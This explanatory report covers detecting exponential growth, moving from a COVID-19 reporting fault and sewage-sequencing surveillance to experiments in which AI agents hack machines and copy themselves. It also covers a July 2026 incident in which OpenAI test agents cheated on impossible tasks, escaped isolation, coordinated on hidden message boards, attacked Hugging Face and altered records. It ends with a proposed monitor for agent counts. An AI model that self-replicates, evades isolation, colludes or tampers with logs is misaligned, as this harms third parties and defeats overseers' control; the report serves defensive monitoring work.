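In autumn 2020 a reporting fault first hid growth in COVID-19 cases and then exaggerated it. Public Health England reported in *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) that 15,841 positive results from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the published daily totals. Of these, 11,968 belonged to the last three days, so the totals were missing about 800 cases a day at first and about 4,000 a day by the end.

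The BBC traced the error to an unsuitable use of Microsoft Excel. According to press reports cited by DIGIT, a spreadsheet for collecting laboratory results reached its maximum size, so the automatic process could not add any more names. Such a fault gets worse as cases rise, because every result beyond the limit is lost. On 30 September the official total was 7,109 but should have been 3,049 higher, so 30% of that day's cases were missing.

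Public Health England found the problem overnight on Friday 2 October and added the missing cases to the weekend's totals, which ZME Science gives as 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday. The apparent surge between 30 September and that Sunday was almost entirely backlog. Without the backlog, the two weekend totals fall from a combined 35,833 to 19,992, or about 10,000 a day, which is close to the corrected total of 10,158 for 30 September. Comparing Sunday's total with the one originally published for 30 September would have given a doubling time of 2.4 days.

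The hidden growth probably did more harm than the false surge. People who tested positive received their results as normal, but The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* points out that contact tracers did not immediately follow up the people they might have infected. Public Health England said the error had not affected the basis for that week's decisions about local action. But the BBC found that the correction raised the number of cases in the North West for the week to 1 October by 92.6%, a figure that includes some results that came in after 2 October.

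Two simple checks could have limited the damage. Comparing the number of positive results laboratories sent with the number included in the totals would have revealed the loss on the first day. Plotting cases by test date would later have spread the backlog over the days it came from. This second check also helps with the ordinary reporting lags that affect every recent count.

### Searching sewage for anything that grows

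The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, has to separate instrument faults from growth in millions of counts at once. In *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed to detect any spreading virus or invasive species, including ones unknown to science, by sequencing whatever DNA and RNA is in sewage and rivers. The method has four steps:

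1. Cut each sequence into overlapping pieces of about 30 to 40 bases, called k-mers, and count how often each k-mer occurs in each sample.
2. Test whether each k-mer has recently begun to increase exponentially, relative to reference genes whose level should stay steady.
3. Join rising k-mers that overlap into longer sequences, since all the k-mers of a spreading organism should rise together.
4. Identify the organism if databases contain it, or design a targeted test for the new sequence. Running that test on stored samples can show when it arrived.

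For step 2, a simple choice is Poisson regression, which gives each k-mer an expected count of

Fₜ · exp(a + rt)

Here Fₜ is the total number of sequences read from sample t, or the number that belong to a stable marker. The regression estimates the starting level a and the growth rate r for each k-mer, then tests whether r is convincingly above zero. Overdispersion makes the regression underestimate the uncertainty in r. A negative binomial version corrects for this but takes longer to compute.

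The consortium also proposed testing the whole system, from the sewer to the alarm. "Red teams" would release known amounts of foreign DNA or RNA without telling the people who collect and sequence the samples. Part of those workers' pay would depend on finding it. The estimated cost was $700 million a year for a US pilot and $5 billion to $15 billion for a complete national system.

### Testing millions of series at once

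If the Observatory tested ten million harmless k-mers a week and accepted a 1% false positive rate for each, it would get 100,000 false flags a week. To get only one, it would need a false positive rate of one in ten million. With normally distributed noise, that requires a limit 5.2 standard deviations above the baseline instead of the usual 3. A growing signal crosses the higher limit only 0.8 doublings after the lower one. But if the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, about 47,000 harmless k-mers will cross the higher limit every week.

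Another approach limits the expected share of flags that are false. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, becomes more lenient when many series show strong evidence. A virus with 30,000 bases has about 30,000 k-mers, which all rise if the virus spreads. If an operator accepts that 10% of flags will be false, all the viral k-mers can pass at a false positive rate of about one in 3,000 per k-mer. About 3,300 harmless k-mers would also pass, but fewer of them should overlap to form a long sequence.

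Neither method removes harmless sequences that really are growing, and in practice this was the bigger problem. *Computational Approaches to Pathogen Detection* (2023) reports that the team worked on growth detection in 2022, then paused because it lacked a long enough series of samples. By July 2025 the team had tried growth detection on 84 billion read pairs from one city. *NAO Updates, July 2025* reports that the team found growing sequences and organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that it could not assemble them all. The team decided to focus on methods it could use sooner. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) explained in April that a simpler version, which tracks only viruses in a reference database, had also missed its target date of early 2025 because the software did not yet handle rare and ambiguous sequences well enough.

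The number of flags that people can review sets the false alarm level, as in the team's detector for engineered viruses. The detector looks for "chimeras", sequences in which part matches a known virus and part does not. On 35 billion read pairs, flagging every suspicious junction the first time it appeared produced 12,000 flags. Requiring two sightings cut this to 14, which the team could check by hand. For a spreading virus, waiting for a second sighting delays detection by about one doubling.

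### How much sequencing early detection takes

The team's paper in *The Lancet Microbe* estimates how common a virus has to be before sequencing finds it. The preprint, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection*, combined sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people had each of 13 viruses. From these, the researchers estimated RA, the fraction of all reads that come from a virus when 1% of people catch it in a week. If detection requires N reads of the virus by the time a fraction c of the population has caught it, the number of reads needed each week is about

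V ≈ N / (100 · RA · c)

For the Covid virus, RA ranged from one in ten million to one in ten billion, depending on the study. With N = 100 and c = 1%, the highest RA requires a billion reads a week and the lowest requires a trillion. On average across the studies, detection at 1% would cost about $2.9 million a year for a virus like Covid and $19,000 for one like norovirus.

Ten times as much sequencing detects a virus 3.3 doublings earlier, whatever its growth rate. The thousandfold range in RA therefore makes the time of detection uncertain by ten doublings, which is a lot for an early-warning system.

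Detecting growth in individual k-mers takes even more data. A read of 150 bases contains 111 k-mers of length 40, so the threshold of 100 reads yields about 11,000 k-mers. If the virus has a 30,000-base genome, each k-mer in the genome has then appeared 0.4 times on average. The outbreak would have to grow 27-fold, or nearly five more doublings, for that average to reach ten. Pooling the k-mers of one virus avoids most of this delay, but for an unknown virus the software must first determine which k-mers belong together.

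*Evaluating Reference-Independent Pipelines for the Detection of Spreading Organisms in Metagenomic Datasets* found that a k-mer method was fast but missed targets at very low abundance. A method based on how fully the reads cover each genome was more sensitive but took 20 days of processor time for two billion reads. At that rate, 84 billion reads would take more than two years of processor time.

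### What the program has detected

The program's reported detections have come from recognizing known pathogens and engineered sequences, not from the growth test. According to SecureBio, the program works through CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequence sewage from across the United States, typically to about a billion read pairs per sample.

In September 2025 the network found measles in a sample from Cook County, Illinois. Poretsky, in *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, attributes the detection to a single infection in an area with more than a million people. SecureBio (2026) reports that by March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times and had also found wild mumps virus and a mumps vaccine strain that US clinics do not use.

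Finding one case among a million people is a far better result than the Covid estimates suggest. Even with the most favorable value of RA, one infection per million people would produce an average of 0.01 reads in a billion. People with measles may shed much more genetic material than people with Covid, or the detection may have been luck. SecureBio says it cannot judge the network's sensitivity without knowing how many monitored areas had measles cases that the network missed.

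The Cook County result also came late for an early warning. CIDRAP dates the sampling to 14 September and the analysis to 3 October, 19 days later. By March 2026, the network's fastest time from sample to notification was seven days. A virus that doubles every three days would double four times in the 12-day difference.

By July 2025, the detector for engineered viruses had processed 892 billion read pairs and flagged 413 groups of reads. Most were false positives. In 43 cases the detector had correctly flagged a genome, but the genome was harmless, and most of these cases came from contamination by other work in a partner's laboratory. Another flag, an engineered piece of cytomegalovirus, was probably laboratory waste from vaccine research. In both situations, reviewers had to find out how a real sequence had got into the sample. SecureBio now has AI models do the initial review of flagged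 reads, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

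## How fast groups of AI agents have grown

There is much less evidence on how AI agents grow in number than on how epidemics and worms spread. Three sets of experiments in 2026 tested agents that copy themselves from machine to machine. The best-documented case outside such experiments is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 1,200 running agents joined an activity nobody had planned.

An agent's language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. To copy itself completely, an agent has to get into another machine, transfer the weights and its own program, and start both. The new machine usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs large models.

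### Copying in under an hour

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, recorded the fastest copying in its tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments in which the researchers told an agent to break into another machine and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered test queries. Models often refused the task, so the table gives success rates with and without refusals.

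| Agent's model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore applies only to the first generation. The agents it installed would run Qwen, with Qwen's lower success rate, and most later growth would depend on them.

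Still, the rate for Claude rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, calls this rise the new part of the research.

Air and colleagues also showed that a copy can make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine with a single prompt, and it spread to three more in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The four machines were on three continents. This run shows three generations of copying but not exponential growth. Each copy had only one new machine to attack, so the number of machines running the model rose one at a time, from one to four.

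With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation faced different targets, so the decline doesn't show that copies get worse. Refusals also varied widely. In the third generation, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs, and counting those as failures lowers that generation's success rate to 1.4%.

### From copying time to doubling time

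Air and colleagues put the time to make one copy at 30 to 60 minutes. In the best case for the agents, every copy keeps making new ones at that pace without failing, so their number doubles every 30 to 60 minutes. That is about as fast as Code Red but far slower than Slammer.

Growth at that rate could not last a day. One agent that doubled every hour would become 16.8 million agents in 24 hours. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that NVIDIA shipped only about 15 to 20 million datacenter GPUs in four years.

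Failed attempts slow growth from the start. If each attempt takes a time T and a share p of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + p in each period T. The doubling time is then

T · ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

The table applies this to the open-weight models' success rates, assuming that failures take as long as successes and that targets never run out.

| Attempts that succeed | Doubling time at 30 minutes per attempt | Doubling time at 60 minutes per attempt |
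|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 33% | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 19% | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 6% | 5.6 hours | 11 hours |

These figures are rough because the success rates come from small numbers of runs. The 33% success rate has a 95% range of about 22% to 47%, which gives doubling times of 1.8 to 3.5 hours if each attempt takes an hour.

Copies also stop spreading when someone removes them or they run out of targets. If a copy makes m attempts before it stops, its reproduction number, the average number of new copies it produces, is mp. At a 33% success rate, a copy has to make more than three attempts for the group to keep growing. At 6%, it has to make more than 16, which takes about 16 hours at the slower pace. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, enough time for 240 attempts at that pace. Removal at that speed would not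 stop the growth, so the supply of suitable targets would matter more.

Air and colleagues think finding targets is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A target has to be reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough GPU, and few servers on the internet meet all three conditions. In the experiments, the agent already knew the target's address. If each attempt also required ten hours of searching, the doubling time at a 33% success rate would be more than a day instead of 2.4 hours.

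The targets were also easy to break into, because each had one simple weakness and no intrusion detection or other defenses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects that even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look much less alarming.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, tested a slower but more varied spread. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and smart devices. An agent started on one machine with no knowledge of the others and ran for seven days without human help. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

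Over 15 runs, the agent gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and placed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. The researchers counted a copy only if the event logs and a direct check of the machine agreed, so the count did not rely on the agent's own records.

These copies spread much more slowly than Palisade's because the agent had to explore an unfamiliar network and make hundreds of calls to the model for each target. The longest line of copies reached five generations in seven days, or about 33 hours per generation. Individual attempts weren't less successful than Palisade's. The agent took control in 44% of attempts and then placed a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled.

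The growth was also not exponential. Guan and colleagues describe it as "initially linear", slowing later as only difficult machines remained. Reaching half the network took about five days, an average of roughly 3.3 new machines a day. At that constant rate, doubling from one machine to two takes 7 hours, but doubling from 8 to 16 takes 58 hours. Projecting a doubling every 7 hours would greatly overestimate the later numbers.

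The linear start is surprising, because more copies should find more targets. Limited computing capacity could be part of the reason. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which allowed about ten simultaneous requests per run. Once a run had more than about ten busy copies, adding more didn't add capacity. Copies also take over the easiest machines first, so later copies face harder targets.

Real growth could be slower or faster than this. A real worm might begin with a single GPU and have less computing power than the shared pool supplied, so Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their timings may be optimistic. Every machine in the test also had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. But a worm that captured many GPUs would not be limited to a fixed supply of computing power, and better models would need fewer attempts.

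The tests also show that the number of copies and their compute use can grow at different rates. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, so copies on the other 28 had to send their requests to a model elsewhere. In a separate test on the GPU machines, the agent placed an ordinary copy in 94% of attempts but also got a local model running in only 69%. A group like this can have many more agents than it has the computing power to run at full speed.

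### Slow copying on cheap devices

Anthropic's tests concerned smaller models on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a self-copying model of this kind to have a doubling time of days. It could still be hard to shut down, because there would be no central place to switch it off. Anthropic expects such systems to rely on widely available, relatively insecure devices (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

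One reason for the slow pace is that a single device may not have enough memory for a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across 15 Android TV boxes, where it worked, but slowly. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. If a complete copy needs 15 boxes, a group has to capture 15 devices for each new working copy, although a smaller model might need fewer.

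The researchers tested copying separately, on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted an agent on one computer and told it to spread. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed every step, and it reached all eight computers in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

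Going from one computer to eight takes only three doublings, so this test can't show whether growth would stay exponential. The doubling time of days is a forecast, not a measured growth rate. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes his conclusion that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". His criticism is reasonable about real-world spread, but the trials still show that GLM-5.2 could carry out the copying steps.

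Another result suggests that later copies could spread faster. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If that were the only step that could fail, the doubling time would drop by about 40%. A monitor that estimated the growth rate from the first few generations would then underestimate later growth.

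Even slow doubling leaves little time to respond. If a group doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months. During a one-week delay in responding, the group would grow fivefold.

### Large files and surplus copies

Copying a large model leaves traces besides the extra copy, such as network traffic. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because of its size, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The largest model in Palisade's tests had about 119 GB of weights, and moving them in an hour takes an average of 264 megabits a second. If the number of copies doubled every hour, the total traffic from copying would also double every hour.

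Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, unusual GPU use and new programs serving models are detectable signals. But they warn that companies working with AI also routinely move large models and start such programs. One 119 GB transfer might be enough to raise an alarm on an office network, while a datacenter would need a baseline for the number of transfers and their usual destinations.

Smaller models weaken the signal. A model with 9 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 4.5 GB, so it would have to make 26 times as many copies, which is nearly five more doublings, to produce the same total traffic. Agents that use a model running elsewhere, like most of those in the Toronto tests, don't have to move weights at all.

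Some agents are supposed to start copies, so a plain count of copies is misleading. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used load-balancing tasks, in which an agent adjusts the number of running copies to the amount of work, and counted the surplus copies. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a system for starting and stopping programs across many machines.

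The count to watch for such a system is the number of copies beyond what the work requires. Suppose each copy can handle 100 requests a minute, and 10 copies are handling 1,000. If requests double and copies rise to 20, there is still no surplus. If requests stay at 1,000 and copies rise to 14, there are four surplus copies, even though the total has grown much less. A surplus can still come from an innocent mistake, such as a bad forecast of demand, and one measurement of it doesn't show whether it will grow.

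In all of these experiments, the researchers set the agents up so that they could copy themselves, and in most they told them to. The results therefore show what agents can do when they try. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by December 2025, though measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

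### The July 2026 incident in numbers

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the problems were impossible, and many of the agents given those problems looked for ways to cheat. Some of those agents set up a shared message board.

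The most detailed counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents.

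| Date in July 2026 | What the counts show |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 July | OpenAI starts the experiments, which launch tens of thousands of agents |
| Evening of 8 July | An agent sends the first message on the main board; within a few hours more than 50 agents have joined and sent over 1,000 messages |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more sets of agents, and many of them join the board |
| 11 July | Messages peak; by the afternoon about 700 agents are taking part in the attack |
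| Early 12 July | Many agents' runs end |
| 13 July | About 1,200 agents have used the board since it began, and activity falls sharply |

(The first row has two dates because the investigators' report gives both.)

These counts are approximate. The investigators had to reconstruct message times, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Agents in the incident had altered parts of roughly 7% of the records examined.

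Growth at the start was about as fast as the best case for copying. Going from one agent to 50 takes 5.6 doublings. If "a few hours" means three to six, the number doubled every 32 to 64 minutes. At those rates, the board would have reached 1,200 agents in another two and a half to five hours. It actually reached that number some time in the next five days. If it took all five, the average doubling time after the first evening was about 25 hours.

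The figure of 1,200 also includes every agent that had ever used the board, so it could never fall. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents as active on the board around the time of the attack. A cumulative count helps establish how many agents an incident has affected, but it would not have fallen on 12 July, when many agents were stopping.

Agents had set up a less popular message board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an earlier board that was wiped and then rebuilt. A count of users would have fallen to zero after the wipe, even though the conditions that let agents build a board had not changed.

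### Recruitment and scheduled launches

A group of agents can grow through copying, in which one agent starts another, or through recruitment, in which agents that are already running join an activity, such as using the message board. It can also grow through scheduled launches, in which a person or an ordinary program starts new agents. Recruitment and scheduled launches can explain the board's growth without any copying.

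The first evening was mostly recruitment, since the agents were already running when they found the board. Recruitment can be exponential at first if members make the board easier to find or more useful to join. It then slows when few suitable agents remain. In the simplest model, the number of agents that join per hour is

b · M · S

where M is the number of members, S is the number of running agents that could still join, and b measures how easily members attract others. This is the same kind of equation as the one for a worm that runs out of vulnerable machines.

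A scheduled launch increases S suddenly. If S doubles, twice as many agents join per hour, even if each agent is no more likely to join. Launches resemble importation in an epidemic, except that the operator knows exactly when new agents arrive and how many.

An operator can therefore separate the effect of larger numbers from that of easier recruitment by following each set of agents from its own launch. As an invented example, suppose a company launches 10,000 agents on Monday and 20,000 on Wednesday, and 2% of each set join a message board within a day. The board grows from 200 members to 600, which looks like a doubling time of about 30 hours, but the share that joins has not changed. If instead 6% of Wednesday's agents join, the board reaches 1,400 members, and Wednesday's agents were three times as likely to join as Monday's. The published counts for the incident don't give the size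 of each set, so they don't show how much of the rise on 10 and 11 July came from larger numbers and how much from easier recruitment.

The attack grew mainly by recruitment from the board. It began in the early morning of 11 July, and by the afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. If it grew from one agent to 700 in 12 hours, the doubling time was about 76 minutes. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around then quickly joined. At that point, the attack could grow much further only if more agents came to the board, and OpenAI was launching more agents that day.

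Recruitment can be faster than copying because it requires no new machine or transfer of weights. The number of agents already running limits how many can be recruited. That limit is high when a company runs tens of thousands at a time. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched.

### Which counts would have shown the growth

Counting the running agents would have been almost useless for detecting recruitment, because an agent that joined a message board was already in the total. The total would have risen when OpenAI launched new sets of agents and fallen when runs ended, and both changes would have looked normal.

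| Count | Launches on 10 and 11 July | Growth of the board | Switch to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents | Yes | No | No |
| Total compute use | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Agents using the board | Only through those that joined | Yes | No |
| Messages between agents | Only through those that joined | Yes | Partly |
| Agents contacting Hugging Face | No | No | Yes |

The entries for compute use are guesses, because the published figures don't give compute use over time. Joining the board may have led agents to work longer. But the agents that joined were a small share of the total, and OpenAI had deliberately given agents widely varying computing budgets. Even if 1,200 of 20,000 similar agents had each used 50% more compute than normal, total use would have risen by only 3%.

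A count of messages would have been much more sensitive. The agents should not have been able to communicate, so the expected count was zero, and even one message was evidence of a fault in the isolation. A monitor would not have needed to wait for exponential growth. Growth would still have mattered for deciding how urgently to respond, because more than 1,000 messages in a few hours was a much more serious sign than one.

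The message count would have been less informative about growth later on, because the biggest relative change came at the start. The total of 70,000 messages over five days averages nearly 600 an hour, only about two to three times the rate on the first evening. When agents switched to attacking Hugging Face, the content of the messages changed more than their number did. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of messages and files were related to the attack.

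Counting agents by task difficulty could also have helped. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. If 93% of the board's members also had these hard tasks, and OpenAI had assigned tasks evenly, members' share of the agents with hard tasks would have been about four times their share of all agents. Any change in behaviour would then have been easier to see among the agents with hard tasks.

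Activity fell on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped because their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended at the same time. The fall was not evidence that anyone had contained the problem, and activity could have risen again if OpenAI had launched another set of runs that day.

### What OpenAI's monitoring detected

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards during these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. It also argued that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The METR and Redwood investigators did not check the report's claims.

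Some monitoring was running and produced warnings before July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a team at OpenAI noticed models escaping their test environment in late May, and that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that staff traced it to agents using a message board and again let the evaluation run. The alert came 11 days before the first message on the main board.

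A better statistical test would not have fixed this, because staff already knew what had caused the alert. They apparently underestimated how far the behaviour could spread. Counting the message board's users every hour after the alert might have given a growth rate, which a single sighting can't. OpenAI later found another trend it could have followed. Unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training", according to its report, as quoted by Forlini. This growth occurred from one stage of training to the next, so an operator would have had to compare the same count across successive versions of a model.

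OpenAI's monitoring gave the researchers no timely warning of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an internal tool flagged unusual requests related to user identities. OpenAI found the cause the next day, eight days after activity on the board had peaked.

The alert on 19 July therefore came about 11 days after the first message on the main board, for a process that had initially doubled in about an hour or less. OpenAI now argues that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do. Even on the slower estimate of the board's early growth, the number of members would have grown sevenfold during a three-hour review.

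## A monitor for agent counts and compute use

An operator of AI agents usually has hourly counts of running instances, processor-hours, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), spending and outgoing data. No published monitor appears to test these counts for exponential growth in the number of agents. Cloud providers and security companies offer tools that cover parts of the problem, and policy researchers have proposed reporting some of the same quantities.

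### Existing tools and proposals

The closest tool in daily use is loop detection in Lambda, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs a customer's program whenever a certain event occurs, such as the arrival of a message. If the program then sends a message that starts it again, it can loop forever. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that each event carries a count of how often its chain has already started the program, and Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs. The check is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions in August.

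This count measures the length of a chain but not its width. If every run started two more, 16 generations would contain 65,535 runs. The check also covers only loops through certain services, so it misses a loop that passes through Amazon's DynamoDB database. Email alerts can take up to 3.5 hours, although Lambda has already stopped the chain by then.

AWS also has a monitor for unusual spending, which allows for seasonal patterns and natural growth. It now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on earlier days, so that daily cycles cause fewer false alarms (AWS, 2025). But it runs only about three times a day, on data up to 24 hours old. It also leaves out models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS tells customers to set budget alerts for those models, which may be the most relevant part of the bill for a company whose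 agents run on Claude.

Some security tools watch for the rapid creation of virtual machines, mainly to catch people mining cryptocurrency on stolen accounts. Datadog's *Anomalous number of Google Compute Engine instances created in multiple zones* describes an alarm for a single user or service account that creates unusually many machines in different zones. *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google infers mining from processor use, memory use and the rapid creation of machines, without looking at the programs inside them.

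Monitoring tools for AI agents mostly track what agents do. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists malicious programs, escapes from isolated environments and data theft among its targets. MuleSoft offers a rogue-agent detector and a kill switch, but customers must register each agent with its own name and ID. An unregistered copy that used its parent's identity would presumably look like the parent.

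Policy proposals cover longer periods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls on AI companies to track how they distribute computing power and which permissions their AI systems have. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests comparing the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones. Anthropic already reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a California state agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory. These figures could show a change over months, but not a group of agents that doubles every hour.

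*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes six warning levels based on seven signs, including unauthorized acquisition of resources. The levels depend on how widespread and harmful incidents are, not on how fast anything is growing.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about detecting uncontrolled AI from outside. One security engineer described years of attempts to flag unusual server behavior automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. This is a reason to build a monitor that looks for one specific pattern, agents starting other agents, rather than for anything unusual.

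The monitor below combines parts of these tools with the statistical tests used for epidemics and worms. It is new, nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### Removing the instances that have an explanation

Suppose 1,200 agents are running. The launch schedule accounts for 600 of them. Another service starts agents automatically to meet demand. Each of these can handle 100 requests an hour, so 50,000 requests an hour require 500 agents. That leaves 1,200 − 600 − 500 = 100 agents, which staff and customers presumably started for their own work.

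The monitor should subtract the number of copies the service needs, not the number it has, so that any surplus stays visible. Zhang and colleagues ran ten load-balancing trials each with Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4, and both models always succeeded in adding copies. Qwen created 66 copies in total and exceeded the number needed in every trial, while Claude created 20 and never exceeded it.

The monitor should count only requests from outside the group of agents as demand. If agents send requests to one another, a growing group creates its own demand, and the scaling system correctly starts more copies to meet it. Adjusting for this internal demand would subtract the growth that the monitor is meant to detect.

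The remaining 100 instances still follow the working day. The monitor can predict each hour from the same hour of the week in four earlier weeks, which makes the prediction errors about 12% larger than the noise. It then raises the prediction to account for ordinary business growth, by about 2% a week for a business that grows by 10% a month.

The monitor leaves the most recent week of data out of its prediction so that new growth doesn't raise the predicted count. It then subtracts the predicted count from the actual count and tests this excess for growth.

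### A threshold based on costs

The operator can use the window-limited likelihood ratio of Liang and colleagues as the test, with a few growth rates, such as doubling times of 30 minutes, one hour, three hours, 12 hours and two days. After an alarm, the operator fits a growth curve to the excess, as in the two-stage worm detector.

The threshold depends on three quantities. C is the cost of a false alarm, λ is how often growing processes begin per hour, and D is the cost of letting the process double once more at the time of the alarm. A longer mean time to false alarm, γ, reduces the cost of false alarms, which is C/γ an hour. It also lets real processes grow larger before the alarm. If harm is proportional to the size of the process at the alarm, which is about σ·√(4r ln γ), the total cost is lowest when

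γ = 2 ln γ · C / (λD)

Since γ is on both sides, the operator solves this by trial and error.

Suppose a false alarm costs $100 in analyst time, a growing process begins once a year on average, and each additional agent costs $250 to find and clean up after. With hourly doubling and a noise standard deviation of 10, the best γ is about 1,100 hours, or one false alarm every six or seven weeks. The monitor then raises the alarm when the process has about 44 agents.

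If each false alarm instead costs $10,000, because it interrupts customers' work, the best γ is about 145,000 hours, or nearly 17 years. The alarm then comes only 23 minutes later, at about 57 agents. For a process that doubles daily, the same change in γ delays the alarm by nine hours. The 17-year figure is much less reliable, because it depends on the far tail of the noise distribution.

C should also include the effect of false alarms on attention. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* reports that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones.

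Because the test searches five growth rates, the threshold must rise from ln γ to ln(5γ), which is 8.6 when γ is 1,100 hours.

### Recording which instance started which

The number of new instances in an hour is

L + a · N

where L is the number that people and scheduled programs launch, N is the number of instances already running, and a is the average number of copies each instance starts per hour. A total shows only the sum. If launches double every hour, the total can double every hour even though a is zero, just as imported cases can make an epidemic appear to grow.

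If every instance has a record of what started it, the operator can count the two parts separately. The operator can then estimate *a* directly by dividing the number of copies started by agents by the number of hours those agents have run. This estimate also avoids most of the background noise, because unrelated instances belong to other family trees.

An agent that starts other agents isn't necessarily part of a group that is multiplying. A coordinating agent may legitimately start 64 workers for a large task, which produces a family tree with one parent, 64 children and no grandchildren. In a group that copies itself, many members become parents and the chains of descent keep getting longer. The record should therefore include each instance's generation as well as its parent.

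A generation count takes up very little space. In an AWS example, it is a code for the program, a colon and the number 5, which means the chain has started this program five times.

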